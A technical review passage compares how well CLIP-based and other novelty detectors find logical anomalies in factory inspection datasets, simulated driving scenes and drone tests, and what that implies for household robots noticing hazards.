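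A detector that embeds written descriptions would inherit these errors, and a small change in the scene may barely affect its score. In *Semantic Scene Difference Detection in Daily Life Patroling by Mobile Robots* (2023), Obinata, Kawaharazuka and colleagues had a robot photograph a laboratory kitchen over two months. A model answered 67 questions about each photograph, such as which objects were visible, and the team measured how far the answers were from those for a reference photograph. Moving a kettle to the next position on an induction hob produced a distance below 0.2. An essentially unchanged desk produced a distance of about 0.14, partly because the robot never stopped in exactly the same place.

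### Comparing images with images

None of these tests of wording applies directly to memory-based detectors. Tong, Liu and colleagues provide more relevant evidence in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). They searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP embedded almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 placed far apart (below 0.6). Nine kinds of visible difference recurred in these pairs, including "state and condition".

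Some changes of state can therefore leave CLIP's embedding almost unchanged. *Lifelong LERF* (2024), a household mapping system, compares CLIP embeddings of a new view with embeddings from a stored 3D map and marks a region as changed when the similarity drops below 0.9. At that threshold, a direct comparison of the images in any of these pairs would report no change. But the pairs came from a deliberate search for CLIP's failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common those failures are.

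Newer models did better on states. In a test with 15 image pairs for each kind of difference, the original CLIP matched both images to their captions in three or six of the state pairs, depending on image resolution. SigLIP did so in eight or nine, and the best model did so in 11. State was one of only two kinds of difference where larger models and more training data helped.

Oprea and Powers (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Basis Vector Metric*. They stored CLIP embeddings of 20 photographs for each state of an object in MIT-States, a collection of photographs labelled with pairs such as "sliced apple". Matching new photographs to these by cosine similarity identified the right state 56% of the time, and a trained variant reached 66%. Each object has about nine states in the full collection, so guessing would score far lower.

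However, these are web photographs with unreliable labels. Sliced apples are often on chopping boards and unripe apples are often on trees, so the match may depend on the surroundings. In a home, the jug stands on the same shelf before and after it cracks, so the surroundings don't help to distinguish the two states. The detector also has no stored examples of the cracked jug to match.

A simulated kitchen comes closer to the household case. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, used image similarity to find frames in which a robot had turned on a burner knob or opened a microwave or cupboard. They compared the current image directly with a picture of the goal, and also tried subtracting the starting images first:

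similarity = cos(current − start, goal − goal's start)

Subtraction with cosine similarity worked best for image goals, and the toy kitchen shows why. Suppose that the unchanging parts of the scene have a combined squared length of 4, that "hob off" and "hob on" are separate vectors of length 0.3, and that each photograph has its own nuisance vector of length 0.4. The direct similarity between two photographs is 0.96 if the hob is in the same state and 0.94 if it is not. Subtraction makes the change much easier to see because it cancels the unchanging parts. The similarity to the goal is then 0.36 if the hob has been turned on and 0 if it is still off.

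Without before-and-after pictures of the hazard, a novelty detector has no direction to check, so it can't use this comparison. The simulated robot's arm also moves as it opens a door, so some of the similarity to pictures from the same scene may come from the arm. Internet pictures don't show that arm and worked less well, but their different surroundings could also explain the drop.

*LIV* (2023) gives another reason for caution, reporting that CLIP largely lacks the ability to track progress through a task. The LIV model is trained to do this, and its embedding distance to a picture of the finished task tends to fall steadily as someone carries the task out. By contrast, *A Dataset and Framework for Learning State-invariant Object Representations* (2024) trains embeddings to stay the same when an object changes state. That helps a robot recognise a folded shirt as the same shirt, but it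 would make the embeddings a poor basis for noticing a cracked jug.

Even if detectors were more sensitive to state, those that rely on memory would still have a problem, because most dangerous household states are normal at other times. Photographs of ordinary days will show a lit hob at dinner and an open fridge while someone unpacks the shopping. A hob left on after everyone is in bed may closely match one of the dinner photographs, apart from the missing cook and the darker room. To catch it for the right reason, the detector would need to compare it with photographs from the same time of day, or record whether anyone was using the hob. The cracked jug has no such match in memory, but the crack may be only a pixel wide and therefore hard to detect.

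## Inspection tests: familiar parts in the wrong number or place

Factory inspection is closer to a controlled test of new combinations than benchmarks of unseen categories are. Detectors are trained only on photographs of correctly assembled products, then must flag both damaged parts and intact parts in the wrong number, place or combination. Detectors that look up one patch or object at a time find damage much more reliably than wrong combinations. Detectors that measure or count parts are far better at finding wrong combinations, but several of the best lose most of that advantage when the lighting or camera distance changes.

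### Five products and their rules

The standard dataset is MVTec LOCO AD, which Bergmann and colleagues introduced in 2022. It has 3,644 photographs of five products. *Towards Training-free Anomaly Detection with Vision and Language Foundation Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the split as 1,772 for training, 304 for validation and 1,568 for testing. The training and validation photographs are all normal. *TMUAD* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) counts 575 normal and 993 abnormal test photographs. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) reports that 561 of the abnormal photographs show logical anomalies. The other 432 show structural anomalies such as scratches, dents and contamination.

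Sugawara and Imamura (2024), in *PUAD*, discuss two of the logical anomalies: a bag with one screw missing and a breakfast box with three oranges instead of two. Neither error has a definite location, because the missing screw could have been anywhere in the bag and any of the three oranges could be the extra one.

The table shows each product's main rules and the AUROC of PatchCore, a widely used memory-based detector. PatchCore stores patch features from normal images and scores a new image by its worst-matching patch. It usually runs on an ordinary image classifier, so its results apply to CLIP only by analogy. The scores come from *UniSLAD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

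| Product | Main rules | Structural | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast box | Two oranges and a peach on one side; cereal, banana chips and almonds on the other | 80.1% | 74.8% |
| Juice bottle | The fruit on the label matches the juice | 98.5% | 93.9% |
| Pushpins | One pin in each of 15 compartments | 87.9% | 63.6% |
| Screw bag | A long screw, a short screw, two nuts and two washers, lying anywhere in the bag | 92.0% | 57.8% |
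| Splicing connectors | Two matching connectors joined by one cable of the right colour | 88.0% | 79.2% |

The screw bag has the largest gap, as expected, since an extra nut matches the nuts in the stored photographs. PatchCore does much better on the juice bottle, perhaps because the labels have fixed positions. A label in the wrong place can put an edge where the stored photographs show only juice.

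### The same detector on damage and on wrong combinations

The gap remains when the patch embeddings come from CLIP. Zhang and colleagues built patch memories that combine CLIP with DINOv2, as did Liu, Hou and colleagues, who also tried storing one CLIP embedding for each object that a segmentation program cut out of the image.

| Detector | Structural | Logical |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 89.3% | 74.0% |
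| CLIP and DINOv2 patches (Zhang and colleagues) | 93.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP and DINOv2 patches (Liu, Hou and colleagues) | 91.1% | 69.7% |
| One CLIP embedding per object (Liu, Hou and colleagues) | 96.4% | 58.1% |
| EfficientAD | 94.7% | 86.8% |

The memory of separate objects was best of the five at finding damage and worst at finding wrong combinations. The formal analysis predicts this, because each of the three oranges closely matches a stored orange, whatever else is in the box.

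PatchCore's logical score ranges from 69.0% in Cohen and colleagues' comparison to 75.4% in Efe and Temizel's. Image preparation may explain part of the difference. PatchCore's default crop cuts the ends off these non-square photographs, so Efe and Temizel resized the whole image instead.

EfficientAD does considerably better on logical anomalies. It trains one network to reproduce another's output on normal images and adds an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds the whole image. Differences between the networks' outputs form an anomaly map, and the highest value on the map becomes the score. However, Sugawara and Imamura found that the map failed completely on the missing screw and the three oranges, which have no single place to mark.

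Detectors that compare the image with text do worse still. WinCLIP, which compares regions of an image with phrases about normal and faulty states, has a logical score of 64.3%, according to *LogicQA* (Kwon, Moon and colleagues, 2025). AnomalyCLIP, which learns its text prompts from other inspection images, scored 57.3% in Efe and Temizel's test and 47.8% on the screw bag, slightly worse than guessing.

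WinCLIP and AnomalyCLIP do far better on MVTec AD, an older dataset whose anomalies are mostly structural. Liu, Hou and colleagues list scores of 91.8% and 90.9%, respectively. The two datasets also contain different products, so the type of anomaly may not explain the whole gap. But *LogicAD* (2025) reports that even on MVTec AD, both detectors have trouble with several categories, such as transistors, where the faults include missing or misplaced parts.

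Many published scores for MVTec LOCO combine structural and logical anomalies, so they don't measure performance on logical anomalies alone. Zhang and colleagues, using only four normal images per product, report combined scores of 68.7% for PatchCore, 71.3% for WinCLIP+ (a version of WinCLIP that also uses normal images) and 86.3% for their own detector, LogSAD.

A combined score can hide a large gap. If all the anomalies share the same normal images, the combined AUROC is the average of the two separate ones, weighted by the number of anomalies of each kind. For Zhang and colleagues' patch detector with the full training set, this gives

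(432 × 93.1 + 561 × 71.8) / 993 = 81.1

The reported figure is 81.0%, and the small difference probably comes from averaging over products. With four normal images, the same patch detector scored 87.3% on structural anomalies and 67.6% on logical ones, so someone who saw only the 81.0% figure might wrongly assume that it handled both fairly well.

### Scoring the whole image instead of its worst patch

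Changing how features are compared can improve detection of logical anomalies without changing the network. Li, Yang and colleagues tested two scoring methods on features from the same image classifier. The first, a patch memory, had an AUROC of 73.4% on logical anomalies and 90.3% on structural ones. The second pooled each image's patch features into one summary and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the summaries of normal images. This raised the AUROC on logical anomalies to 91.1% but lowered it on structural ones to 86.2%.

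The pooled summary ignores patch positions, so its advantage probably comes from measuring how much of each item is present. A third orange increases the total amount of orange, which barely varies between normal boxes, so the Mahalanobis distance weights the change heavily.

A histogram of patch features keeps more detail than their average and detects logical anomalies better. The histogram method of Cohen and colleagues, which counts patch features along random directions, scored 86.1% on these anomalies, compared with 79.7% for averaging. Adding histograms of the raw pixel colours raised the score to 91.2%, with the largest gain on pushpins. GCAD, a detector that learns to reconstruct normal images, still did better on pushpins, at 97.5% compared with 88.9%, probably because the histograms ignore position. On the screw bag, where position doesn't matter, the histogram method scored 81.1%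 and GCAD 56.0%.

Sugawara and Imamura added a Mahalanobis score for the whole image to EfficientAD, using features that EfficientAD already computes. This raised the combined score for both kinds of anomaly from 89.0% to 93.1%, and from 69.4% to 81.1% for the screw bag.

### Segmenting and counting the parts

Other detectors measure the parts explicitly. ComAD, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Component-aware anomaly detection framework for adjustable and logical industrial visual inspection*, works in four steps:

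1. It groups patch features from normal images into five clusters, using DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2.
2. It uses the clusters to divide each image into regions and discards background and noise.
3. It measures the area and average colour of each remaining kind of part.
4. It compares these measurements with those of the closest normal images.

ComAD needs colour because DINO puts oranges and peaches in the same cluster. Area alone becomes unreliable when there are many objects, because small errors in each object's area add up, so ComAD can also count separate regions. It scores 87.7% on logical anomalies but only 74.6% on structural ones, since a scratched screw, for example, has almost the same area and colour as an intact one.

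The later detectors CSAD and SALAD combine measurements of the parts with checks of their appearance. Both learn from artificial errors, as Efe and Temizel describe. CSAD learns to segment parts using normal images with extra parts pasted in, then compares histograms of the segmented parts with normal ones. SALAD learns from maps of the product's layout in which parts have been erased or redrawn. The published logical scores are 96.7% for CSAD and 96.5% for SALAD. CSAD reaches 99.9% on the screw bag, so the photographs contain the information that PatchCore misses.

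Detectors that need no training still score lower. Three from 2026 have logical scores of 91.6% (Li, Yang and colleagues), 90.2% (Huang, Cai and colleagues, *EviRef*) and 89.0% (*Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*). The screw bag is the hardest product for the first and third, at 78.5% and 77.2%. *EviRef* segments the parts and scores 88.1% on the screw bag.

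### Rules, questions and written records

A language model can also help define what a correct product looks like. For LogSAD, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4V to propose which parts to look for and what to check, based on a few normal images and the dataset's written rules. One check is that the box holds 15 pushpins, and another is that the fruit on the label matches the colour of the juice, which CLIP identifies. LogSAD combines these checks with the patch memory and with a comparison of the whole set of parts.

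On logical anomalies, the rules scored 78.2% on their own, the set of parts 80.6% and the patches 71.8%. Together they scored 89.3%, so they must catch partly different errors. The rules scored only 58.0% on structural anomalies, as expected, because none of them covers scratches.

Kwon and colleagues use a vision-language model to write a checklist. The model describes three normal images using a written definition of the product, summarises what they share and turns the summary into yes-or-no questions. The team drops any question the model gets wrong on more than a fifth of a set of normal images. For each new image, the model answers five versions of each remaining question, and the method flags the product if the majority answer to any question is "no". With GPT-4o, the method scored 87.6% on logical anomalies. It scored 98.4% on pushpins but 71.5% on the screw bag, even though the team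 used other programs to mask backgrounds and cut out individual objects to make counting easier.

Embedding a free description of a scene works much less well than comparing structured records of its objects. Liu, Hou and colleagues used a vision-language model to describe each image, then compared the embedded descriptions with those of normal images. The logical score was 54.0% with CLIP's text network and 55.9% with a dedicated language model. It rose to 88.4% when they instead recorded the name, number, rough position and total size of each kind of object and compared the records entry by entry. A detector that embeds sentences about a kitchen might therefore do better with structured records, although this method also required training CLIP to name the parts.

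### A CLIP memory on everyday objects

The most direct test of a simple CLIP detector uses a different dataset, VID-AD. It has ten scenes of objects such as fruit, dishes, tools and stationery, photographed against three backgrounds, in low light and out of focus. All its anomalies are logical. Huang and colleagues stored one CLIP embedding for each of 50 normal images per scene and condition, then scored new images by their average distance to the five closest stored embeddings. Sinha and colleagues tested a CLIP detector of almost the same design on driving scenes.

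The CLIP memory had an AUROC of 71.5%, compared with 50.3% for PatchCore, so CLIP embeddings of whole images do respond to some logical anomalies. But the anomalies include replacements. In one example, tomatoes and a potato replace the usual fruit, which the definition used for the kitchen would count as new objects rather than a new arrangement.

Huang and colleagues combined the CLIP score with a score for the area each kind of part covers and a score for the parts' relative positions and sizes. When an object had been replaced, the CLIP score contributed 49.5% of the total anomaly signal, more than either of the others. When an object was in the wrong place, it contributed 11.3%, while the score for relative positions and sizes contributed 75.0%. These shares suggest that the CLIP memory responds much more to what is present than to where it is, although they aren't detection rates.

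The position score worked well with few photographs. With all three scores combined, detection of misplaced objects rose from 69.1% with five normal images to 98.9% with 20. The CLIP score depended heavily on the setting. When the memory contained only white-background photographs, its AUROC on the other four conditions fell from 72.0% to 60.6%, while the area and position scores each lost less than four points.

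### When the light or the camera distance changes

Efe and Temizel tested this weakness in October 2026, using only the normal test images and logical anomalies from MVTec LOCO. They randomly assigned each image one of seven conditions: unchanged; 20%, 40% or 60% darker; or 5%, 10% or 15% smaller, with the edges extended to fill the frame. None of these changes breaks a product rule. They then calculated a single AUROC for the mixture and averaged the results over 100 random assignments.

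A detector can lose accuracy in two ways. It may become worse at separating abnormal from normal images that are equally dark, or it may still separate them but give all dark images higher abnormality scores, so that a dark normal image scores higher than a bright abnormal one. The table shows these losses separately, in percentage points.

| Detector | Original images | Mixed conditions | Lost within conditions | Lost by mixing conditions |
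|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 73.9% | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 65.7% | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| AnomalyCLIP | 57.3% | 54.3% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2% | 92.5% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

SALAD and CSAD, the two best detectors on the original images, lost the most performance on the altered ones. Under the strongest changes, both gave most normal products a higher anomaly score than a typical faulty product in an unaltered photograph. Setting a separate threshold for each lighting condition could recover much of SALAD's loss but little of CSAD's. SALAD also had an unfair advantage because its part maps came from the unaltered photographs.

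For every detector except SALAD, shrinking all the images by 5% lowered AUROC more than darkening them by 20%. Shrinking reduced CSAD's AUROC to 74.7% and LogSAD's to 75.7%, compared with 92.2% and 87.5% after darkening. SALAD scored 94.7% on the smaller images and 89.4% on the darker ones.

Efe and Temizel's own detector is a classifier that learns to tell edited images from the originals, rather than measuring distance from normal images. To make the edited images, a person describes the product, GPT-5 proposes 20 ways to break its rules, and an image editor applies these errors to normal photographs. People remove the bad edits before training. The version in the table wasn't trained on changes in brightness or size. Its stability may come from learning to compare faulty and normal products under the same conditions, though the researchers haven't isolated the cause.

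They also found that giving each group of similar normal images its own class raised the score for juice bottles from 92.2% to 97.0%. The bottles come in three flavours, and a classifier with one "normal" class might learn that every label and every colour is acceptable without learning which belong together.

These changes were digital. Real low light also adds noise and uneven shadows, which might affect the classifier more. The classifier's training depends on a list of possible errors, and the researchers didn't separately test real errors missing from the list.

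### From a product to a kitchen

The methods that summarise or count parts benefit from the fixed contents of packed products. The contents of a kitchen vary, so these methods would probably raise many false alarms in a home. For example, a third orange is a fault in a breakfast box that should hold two, but it is normal in a fruit bowl. The methods might also miss the towel on the hob, because moving it there hardly changes how much towel, pan and hob the picture contains.

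A measure of relative position is better suited to the towel, but it depends on a steady camera. Huang and colleagues' detector rated a normal tray of cookies as more abnormal than 86% of the faulty ones because someone had turned the tray by about 45 degrees. A robot sees its kitchen from a new angle whenever it moves. If its camera is two metres from the hob, backing up by about 10 cm makes the hob look 5% smaller, the same change in size that lowered CSAD's score by 23 points.

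The results are more encouraging for damage such as the crack in the jug, which an inspector would class as a structural anomaly. Patch memories detect such faults well in close-up product photographs, but a jug on a shelf across the room would cover far fewer pixels.

The nearest household equivalent to an inspection line is a fixed camera above the hob. A model could check the camera's images against a written rule, such as "only pans may stand on a lit ring", as Kwon and colleagues do with their products. The rule would exclude a towel, a chopping board or a pile of post without anyone having to list them. The model would still have to recognise that the ring is lit, a state these models often get wrong.

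## Driving and aircraft simulations: familiar objects in odd settings

Driver-assistance software has misjudged familiar objects in odd places. Roboticists rebuilt two such incidents in a driving simulator to test novelty detectors, and a CLIP memory that included the same roads flagged most of the scenes. But the scenes contained both odd combinations and things that looked new in themselves, so the result doesn't prove that CLIP detected the combinations.

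### Two incidents with Tesla cars

In April 2021, the owner of a Tesla Model 3 noticed that Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, kept braking on the same stretch of road. According to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*, the cause was a large stop sign printed on a billboard. In a video the owner posted, the car slows from 35 miles per hour to a stop in the middle of the road.

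A few weeks later, another Model 3 was following a truck at about 80 miles per hour when its display showed traffic lights that seemed to stream out of the truck. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* explains that the truck was carrying deactivated traffic lights. Elhafsi and colleagues cite this as a case of Autopilot disengaging, but in Futurism's account the car never seemed to brake for the lights.

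The software arguably recognised the objects correctly both times. The lights on the truck were real traffic lights, and common collections of driving images don't distinguish working lights from ones a driver should ignore. A monitor that only checks whether the car has recognised each object correctly would therefore detect no problem. Elhafsi and colleagues introduced the term "semantic anomaly" for these cases. The truck is the closer parallel to a towel on a lit hob because its traffic lights, like the towel, are real objects, while the billboard shows only a picture of a stop sign.

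### Rebuilding the incidents

Elhafsi and colleagues recreated both cases in CARLA, a driving simulator. They built 16 scenarios with a stop sign pictured on a billboard or poster and 18 with a truck carrying a traffic light. In another 15, an aeroplane, boat, elephant, robot or train stood in the next lane. Twenty normal scenarios had ordinary stop signs or traffic lights. The simulated car obeyed any sign or light it detected, and the odd scenes made it stop in dangerous places, such as the middle of a junction.

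The team compared three monitors:

- **A language-model monitor.** An object detector called OWL-ViT listed what was in view, with short phrases for location, such as "near the road". OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model older than GPT-4, then reasoned about whether anything on the list could confuse the car.
- **SCOD.** This measures how uncertain a separate object detector is about its own output.
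- **A Mahalanobis detector.** This applies the Mahalanobis distance to features from an ordinary object detector rather than CLIP.

The first figure in each cell is the share of odd objects the monitor caught. The second is the share of normal frames it wrongly flagged during the same drives, while the odd object was out of view.

| Monitor | Stop sign on billboard | Traffic light on truck | Strange object | All |
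|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% / 14% | 84% / 20% | 100% / 7% | 92% / 12% |
| SCOD | 13% / 11% | 63% / 3% | 7% / 11% | 30% / 9% |
| Mahalanobis | 31% / 30% | 47% / 23% | 67% / 50% | 48% / 37% |

The detection rate counts an odd object as caught if the monitor raises an alarm in any frame that shows it, whereas the false-alarm rate counts individual frames. This makes every monitor look better than it is. Suppose a billboard is in view for five frames, or 2.5 seconds at the study's two frames a second. A detector that flags 30% of frames at random would catch it 83% of the time. Real alarms cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so this rate would be lower in practice, but not below 30%. The Mahalanobis detector's 31% on billboards is therefore no evidence that it responded to them.

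The detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of frames from the normal drives. The detector flagged 37% of the normal frames from the drives with odd objects, probably because those drives passed through surroundings that looked different.

The language-model monitor did much better, but it also had many false alarms. It flagged 22% of all normal frames and 46% of frames in normal drives with traffic lights. Many of these errors came from OWL-ViT, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the team corrected the object lists using the simulator's records, the monitor caught all 50 odd objects and flagged 8% of normal frames. In two examples where it was wrong, changing the order of the list reversed its classification.

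Elhafsi and colleagues point out two features of the scenes that could help a detector even if it can't recognize the combination. The truck was a Tesla Cybertruck, which the car's own vision system often failed to detect. SCOD is designed to detect this kind of uncertainty, and its 63% on trucks is far above its other results. The strange objects were rather cartoonish, and the Mahalanobis detector caught them more often than anything else. The billboards had neither feature, and on them both detectors did little or no better than their false-alarm rates.

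### A CLIP memory on the same roads

Sinha and colleagues used the same simulated scenes to test their monitoring system, AESOP. When its fast, memory-based detector raises an alarm, a slower language model determines whether the robot needs to act. One version of the fast detector uses CLIP image embeddings.

The team appears to have left out the strange objects. They describe only billboards and trucks, and their figure of 40% for both SCOD and the Mahalanobis detector matches the earlier results for those 35 objects alone (14 of 35). This makes the test more relevant to household scenes, because detecting strange objects, such as an elephant on the road, no longer raises the score.

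The CLIP detector ran with two memories, one that included normal views of the test routes and one that held only other routes. The table compares it with GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that processes images directly, and with a detector that uses Mistral, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, to embed written lists of the objects in each scene.

| Detector | Odd scenes flagged | Normal scenes flagged |
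|---|---|---|
| CLIP, test routes in memory | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP, only other routes in memory | 99% | 57% |
| Mistral, test routes in memory | 95% | 5% |
| Mistral, only other routes in memory | 96% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |

This comparison is the most direct evidence of how a CLIP memory behaves in a robot's surroundings, because the memory changed while the network, the scoring rule and the kinds of odd scene stayed the same. The normal images contained nothing odd in either test, so the extra false alarms probably came from the look of the unfamiliar roads. Sinha and colleagues write that CLIP's embeddings mix visual features with meaning.

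The rise from 86% to 99% probably has the same cause. The surroundings were now new to the detector too, while the billboards and trucks were no odder than before. If unfamiliar surroundings alone trigger an alarm 57% of the time, and the odd object independently triggers one 86% of the time, at least one of them would trigger an alarm in 94% of odd scenes.

The second memory has no stored view that matches the new road's buildings, trees and light, so it corresponds to a larger nuisance vector in the toy kitchen.

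Part of the jump in false alarms may come from the threshold instead. Near-duplicate frames from the same drive would have made it strict. That does no harm on stored roads, but images from a new road have no such close matches, so ordinary ones can be flagged. Leaving out the whole drive when setting the threshold, as Ronecker and colleagues did, should reduce the false alarms, though the detector would probably also miss more of the odd scenes.

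A household robot that raised 48 false alarms a day at a false-alarm rate of 5% would raise about 547 at 57%. The robot could keep photographs of every room, which would make its situation similar to the favourable test. But moved furniture, new curtains and winter light would gradually make even a familiar kitchen differ from its photographs, bringing the robot's situation closer to the test on unfamiliar roads.

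The Cybertruck can't explain all of the 86%. If the mix of scenes was the same as before, 19 trucks and 16 billboards, the detector would have had to flag about 11 of the billboards to reach 86%, even if it had flagged every truck. So CLIP's embedding probably changed when a stop sign appeared in an odd place, on a billboard beside a familiar road.

However, the simulated billboard was itself an addition to the route. A billboard with a shampoo advertisement in the same spot, or a Cybertruck loaded with pipes, might have raised the score just as much. Sinha and colleagues report no such controls. The result is therefore equally consistent with a detector that responds to a stop sign in the wrong place and one that responds to any large new object by the road.

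### Putting the scene into words first

The Mistral detector seems to handle new roads much better, with a false-alarm rate of 19% compared with CLIP's 57%. A list of objects leaves out the colour of the buildings and the angle of the sun. Sinha and colleagues conclude that differences in visual appearance don't affect this approach. But the Mistral detector's false-alarm rate still nearly quadrupled, perhaps because a new road also has different objects beside it. MPNet, a smaller text-embedding model, also got worse, with its average accuracy on odd and normal scenes falling from 82% to 72%.

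The text detectors also had a large advantage over CLIP because the researchers used the simulator's records to correct the detectors' object lists, removing false detections and adding the odd object whenever OWL-ViT had missed it. A phrase such as "image of a stop sign on a billboard" already states the unusual relation, so the text embedding only had to register an unfamiliar phrase, while CLIP had to find the relation in the pixels. With OWL-ViT's uncorrected lists, the Mistral detector's accuracy fell from 94% to 70%.

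In a kitchen, using the corrected lists would be like having someone write "towel on a lit hob" for the robot. The uncorrected result better indicates what the robot could do alone, although OWL-ViT may work better on real photographs than on CARLA's simulated images.

The smaller text model, MPNet, also became less accurate as the number of objects in a scene rose, while the larger model, Mistral, stayed about as accurate. A kitchen may contain dozens of objects, so a detector that embeds them all as one list would probably need Mistral or a model of similar size.

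Sinha and colleagues also tested text embeddings without any images. They generated 1,551 written scenes for a warehouse robot, 840 for a self-driving taxi and 18,400 for an air taxi. Some of the odd scenes contained a dangerous object, such as a leaking bleach bottle on a conveyor belt. Others contained an odd combination, such as two forklifts colliding, a traffic light on a truck or a rooftop on fire.

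A combination such as "icy helipad" counted as a single concept, so the detector received it as a ready-made phrase. This makes the task easier than the visual one.

With 80% of the normal air-taxi scenes in memory, Mistral classified 94% of scenes correctly and MPNet 93%. GPT-4 scored 86% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it answered at once. It had no access to the stored scenes, so it had to judge from general knowledge what was unusual for an air taxi. These accuracies cover both new objects and new combinations, so they don't measure how well the detectors handled combinations alone.

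### A familiar drone in the wrong place

In one test on real hardware, Sinha and colleagues put a known object where it caused a problem. They flew a small drone over a floor scattered with objects, including a bicycle tyre, a football and a drill. The drone was meant to land on a red box. The detector's memory already contained other drones on the ground, where they were harmless. When a drone was on the red box instead, the detector raised the alarm, and the flying drone landed on a blue box. When drones occupied both boxes, it flew to a holding area and hovered.

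This test is the closest in these studies to the towel on the hob, because the object was familiar and only its place had changed. The stored views of drones on the ground also serve as a rough control, since a drone alone should not have triggered the alarm.

However, this test used embeddings of text, not images. OWL-ViT labelled each object as "on the ground" or "on the red box", and MPNet embedded the resulting description. The researchers built the memory by writing a description for every combination of up to four objects detected during normal flights. They included the label "on the red box" because they knew in advance that the box mattered. A kitchen version would need labels such as "on the lit hob", and a detector that could tell whether the hob was lit.

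The threshold is usually set using only normal scenes, but the researchers also collected images with unseen objects and with objects on top of the box, then chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of the odd images. The detector had therefore been adjusted using examples of obstructed landing sites before the demonstration. The flights show that the approach can work, but there were too few to establish a detection rate.

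When the harmless keyboard set off the alarm, the slower language model, GPT-3.5, dismissed it. This second check makes occasional false alarms tolerable. In the written air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for an emergency measure in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. But GPT-3.5 took about three seconds for each check on the drone, while the fast detector took about a twentieth of a second. A fast detector that flagged 57% of normal scenes would keep the slow model running most of the time.

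*Foundation models on the bridge* adapts the same two-stage design to a ship in a harbour, where a diver's flag or a nearby fire can change what the ship should do. But its fast alarm has had only a small test, and the study focuses on choosing a safe manoeuvre after the alarm.

### Patches and whole objects

Ronecker and colleagues returned to the CARLA scenes in 2025 with DINOv2, the vision-only network, so their results apply to CLIP only by analogy. They compared a detector that looks up each small patch of the image with one that averages the patches within each object's outline. Both had an optional filter that removes small flagged areas. They also tested a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the share of odd frames caught, followed by the share of normal frames flagged.

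| Detector | Stop sign on billboard | Traffic light on truck | Strange object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 4% / 41% | 37% / 55% | 57% / 48% |
| Patches, filtered | 4% / 33% | 37% / 38% | 57% / 33% |
| Objects | 6% / 28% | 47% / 27% | 31% / 23% |
| Objects, filtered | 17% / 11% | 54% / 17% | 37% / 18% |
| GPT-4o | 12% / 3% | 30% / 6% | 62% / 8% |

The patch detector did best on strange objects and almost completely failed on billboards. Its memory contained billboards and traffic lights but no strange objects. Ronecker and colleagues base their conclusion about visual novelty largely on this contrast. The Cybertruck was also absent from the memory, which is consistent with the detector marking the truck but not its traffic light.

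Detections may have been scored more strictly than false alarms. Under the paper's definition, a detection counts only if the marked area overlaps sufficiently with the true anomaly, while any marked area in a normal frame counts as a false alarm. If the published rates follow this definition, the patch detector may have raised alarms in many more odd frames than the table suggests, but in the wrong part of the image. Its rates would then not be directly comparable with those from the two earlier studies. Either way, the detector rarely found the billboards.

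Looking up whole objects helped with the trucks. With filtering, this detector caught 54% of the truck frames and flagged 17% of normal ones, a larger gap than for strange objects. It also tended to mark the truck and its load together. This could mean the averaged embedding carries some context, but the unfamiliar truck could produce the same result. The billboards are a better test of a new combination because both parts appear in normal scenes, and the gap for them was only six points.

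No single threshold suited all three kinds of scene. Billboard scenes scored close to normal ones, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag much of the ordinary street. Ronecker and colleagues chose the thresholds and filter size by trial, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. But their memory was small, and a larger one with more kinds of building and vegetation would probably reduce false alarms.

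GPT-4o also missed most of the billboards. It described one as a useful safety reminder and classified the scene as normal. It flagged a truck carrying a traffic light, which counts as a success, but its reason was that the truck was badly aligned. Its 12% result doesn't show how well current models can handle such scenes.

### Tests since 2025

Some newer driving systems would discard these anomalies. The pipeline in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) first marks regions that might be abnormal, then uses CLIP to compare each one with 19 known classes, such as "a car" or "a traffic light". It confirms a region as an anomaly if it matches none of the classes, and otherwise drops it as a normal object. This should reduce false alarms about ordinary cars, but the system would also drop a traffic light on a truck, because it still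 matches "a traffic light".

*Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Stricker and Rambach, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to treat an object and its surroundings separately. If a normal scene and an abnormal one have the same embedding, a detector that uses only the embedding must classify both the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. The argument is sound, but it applies fully only when the embeddings are identical. CLIP's embeddings of rearranged scenes usually differ, as the probes for colour showed, but the difference is small, which makes detection difficult in practice. The paper's modified CLIP, CC-CLIP, learns whether an object suits its context, and it clearly outperformed other CLIP-based detectors on real-world contextual anomalies.

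Text embeddings can also be used to compare a scene with known dangers instead of known normal scenes. The method in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) starts with about ten written failure modes for each setting and uses embeddings to check whether a new description is close to one of them. A version that compared descriptions only with the word "Safe" did poorly. In a home, a failure mode such as "fabric touching something hot" could cover both a towel on a hob and a curtain against a heater, but a person or a language model would have to write it first.

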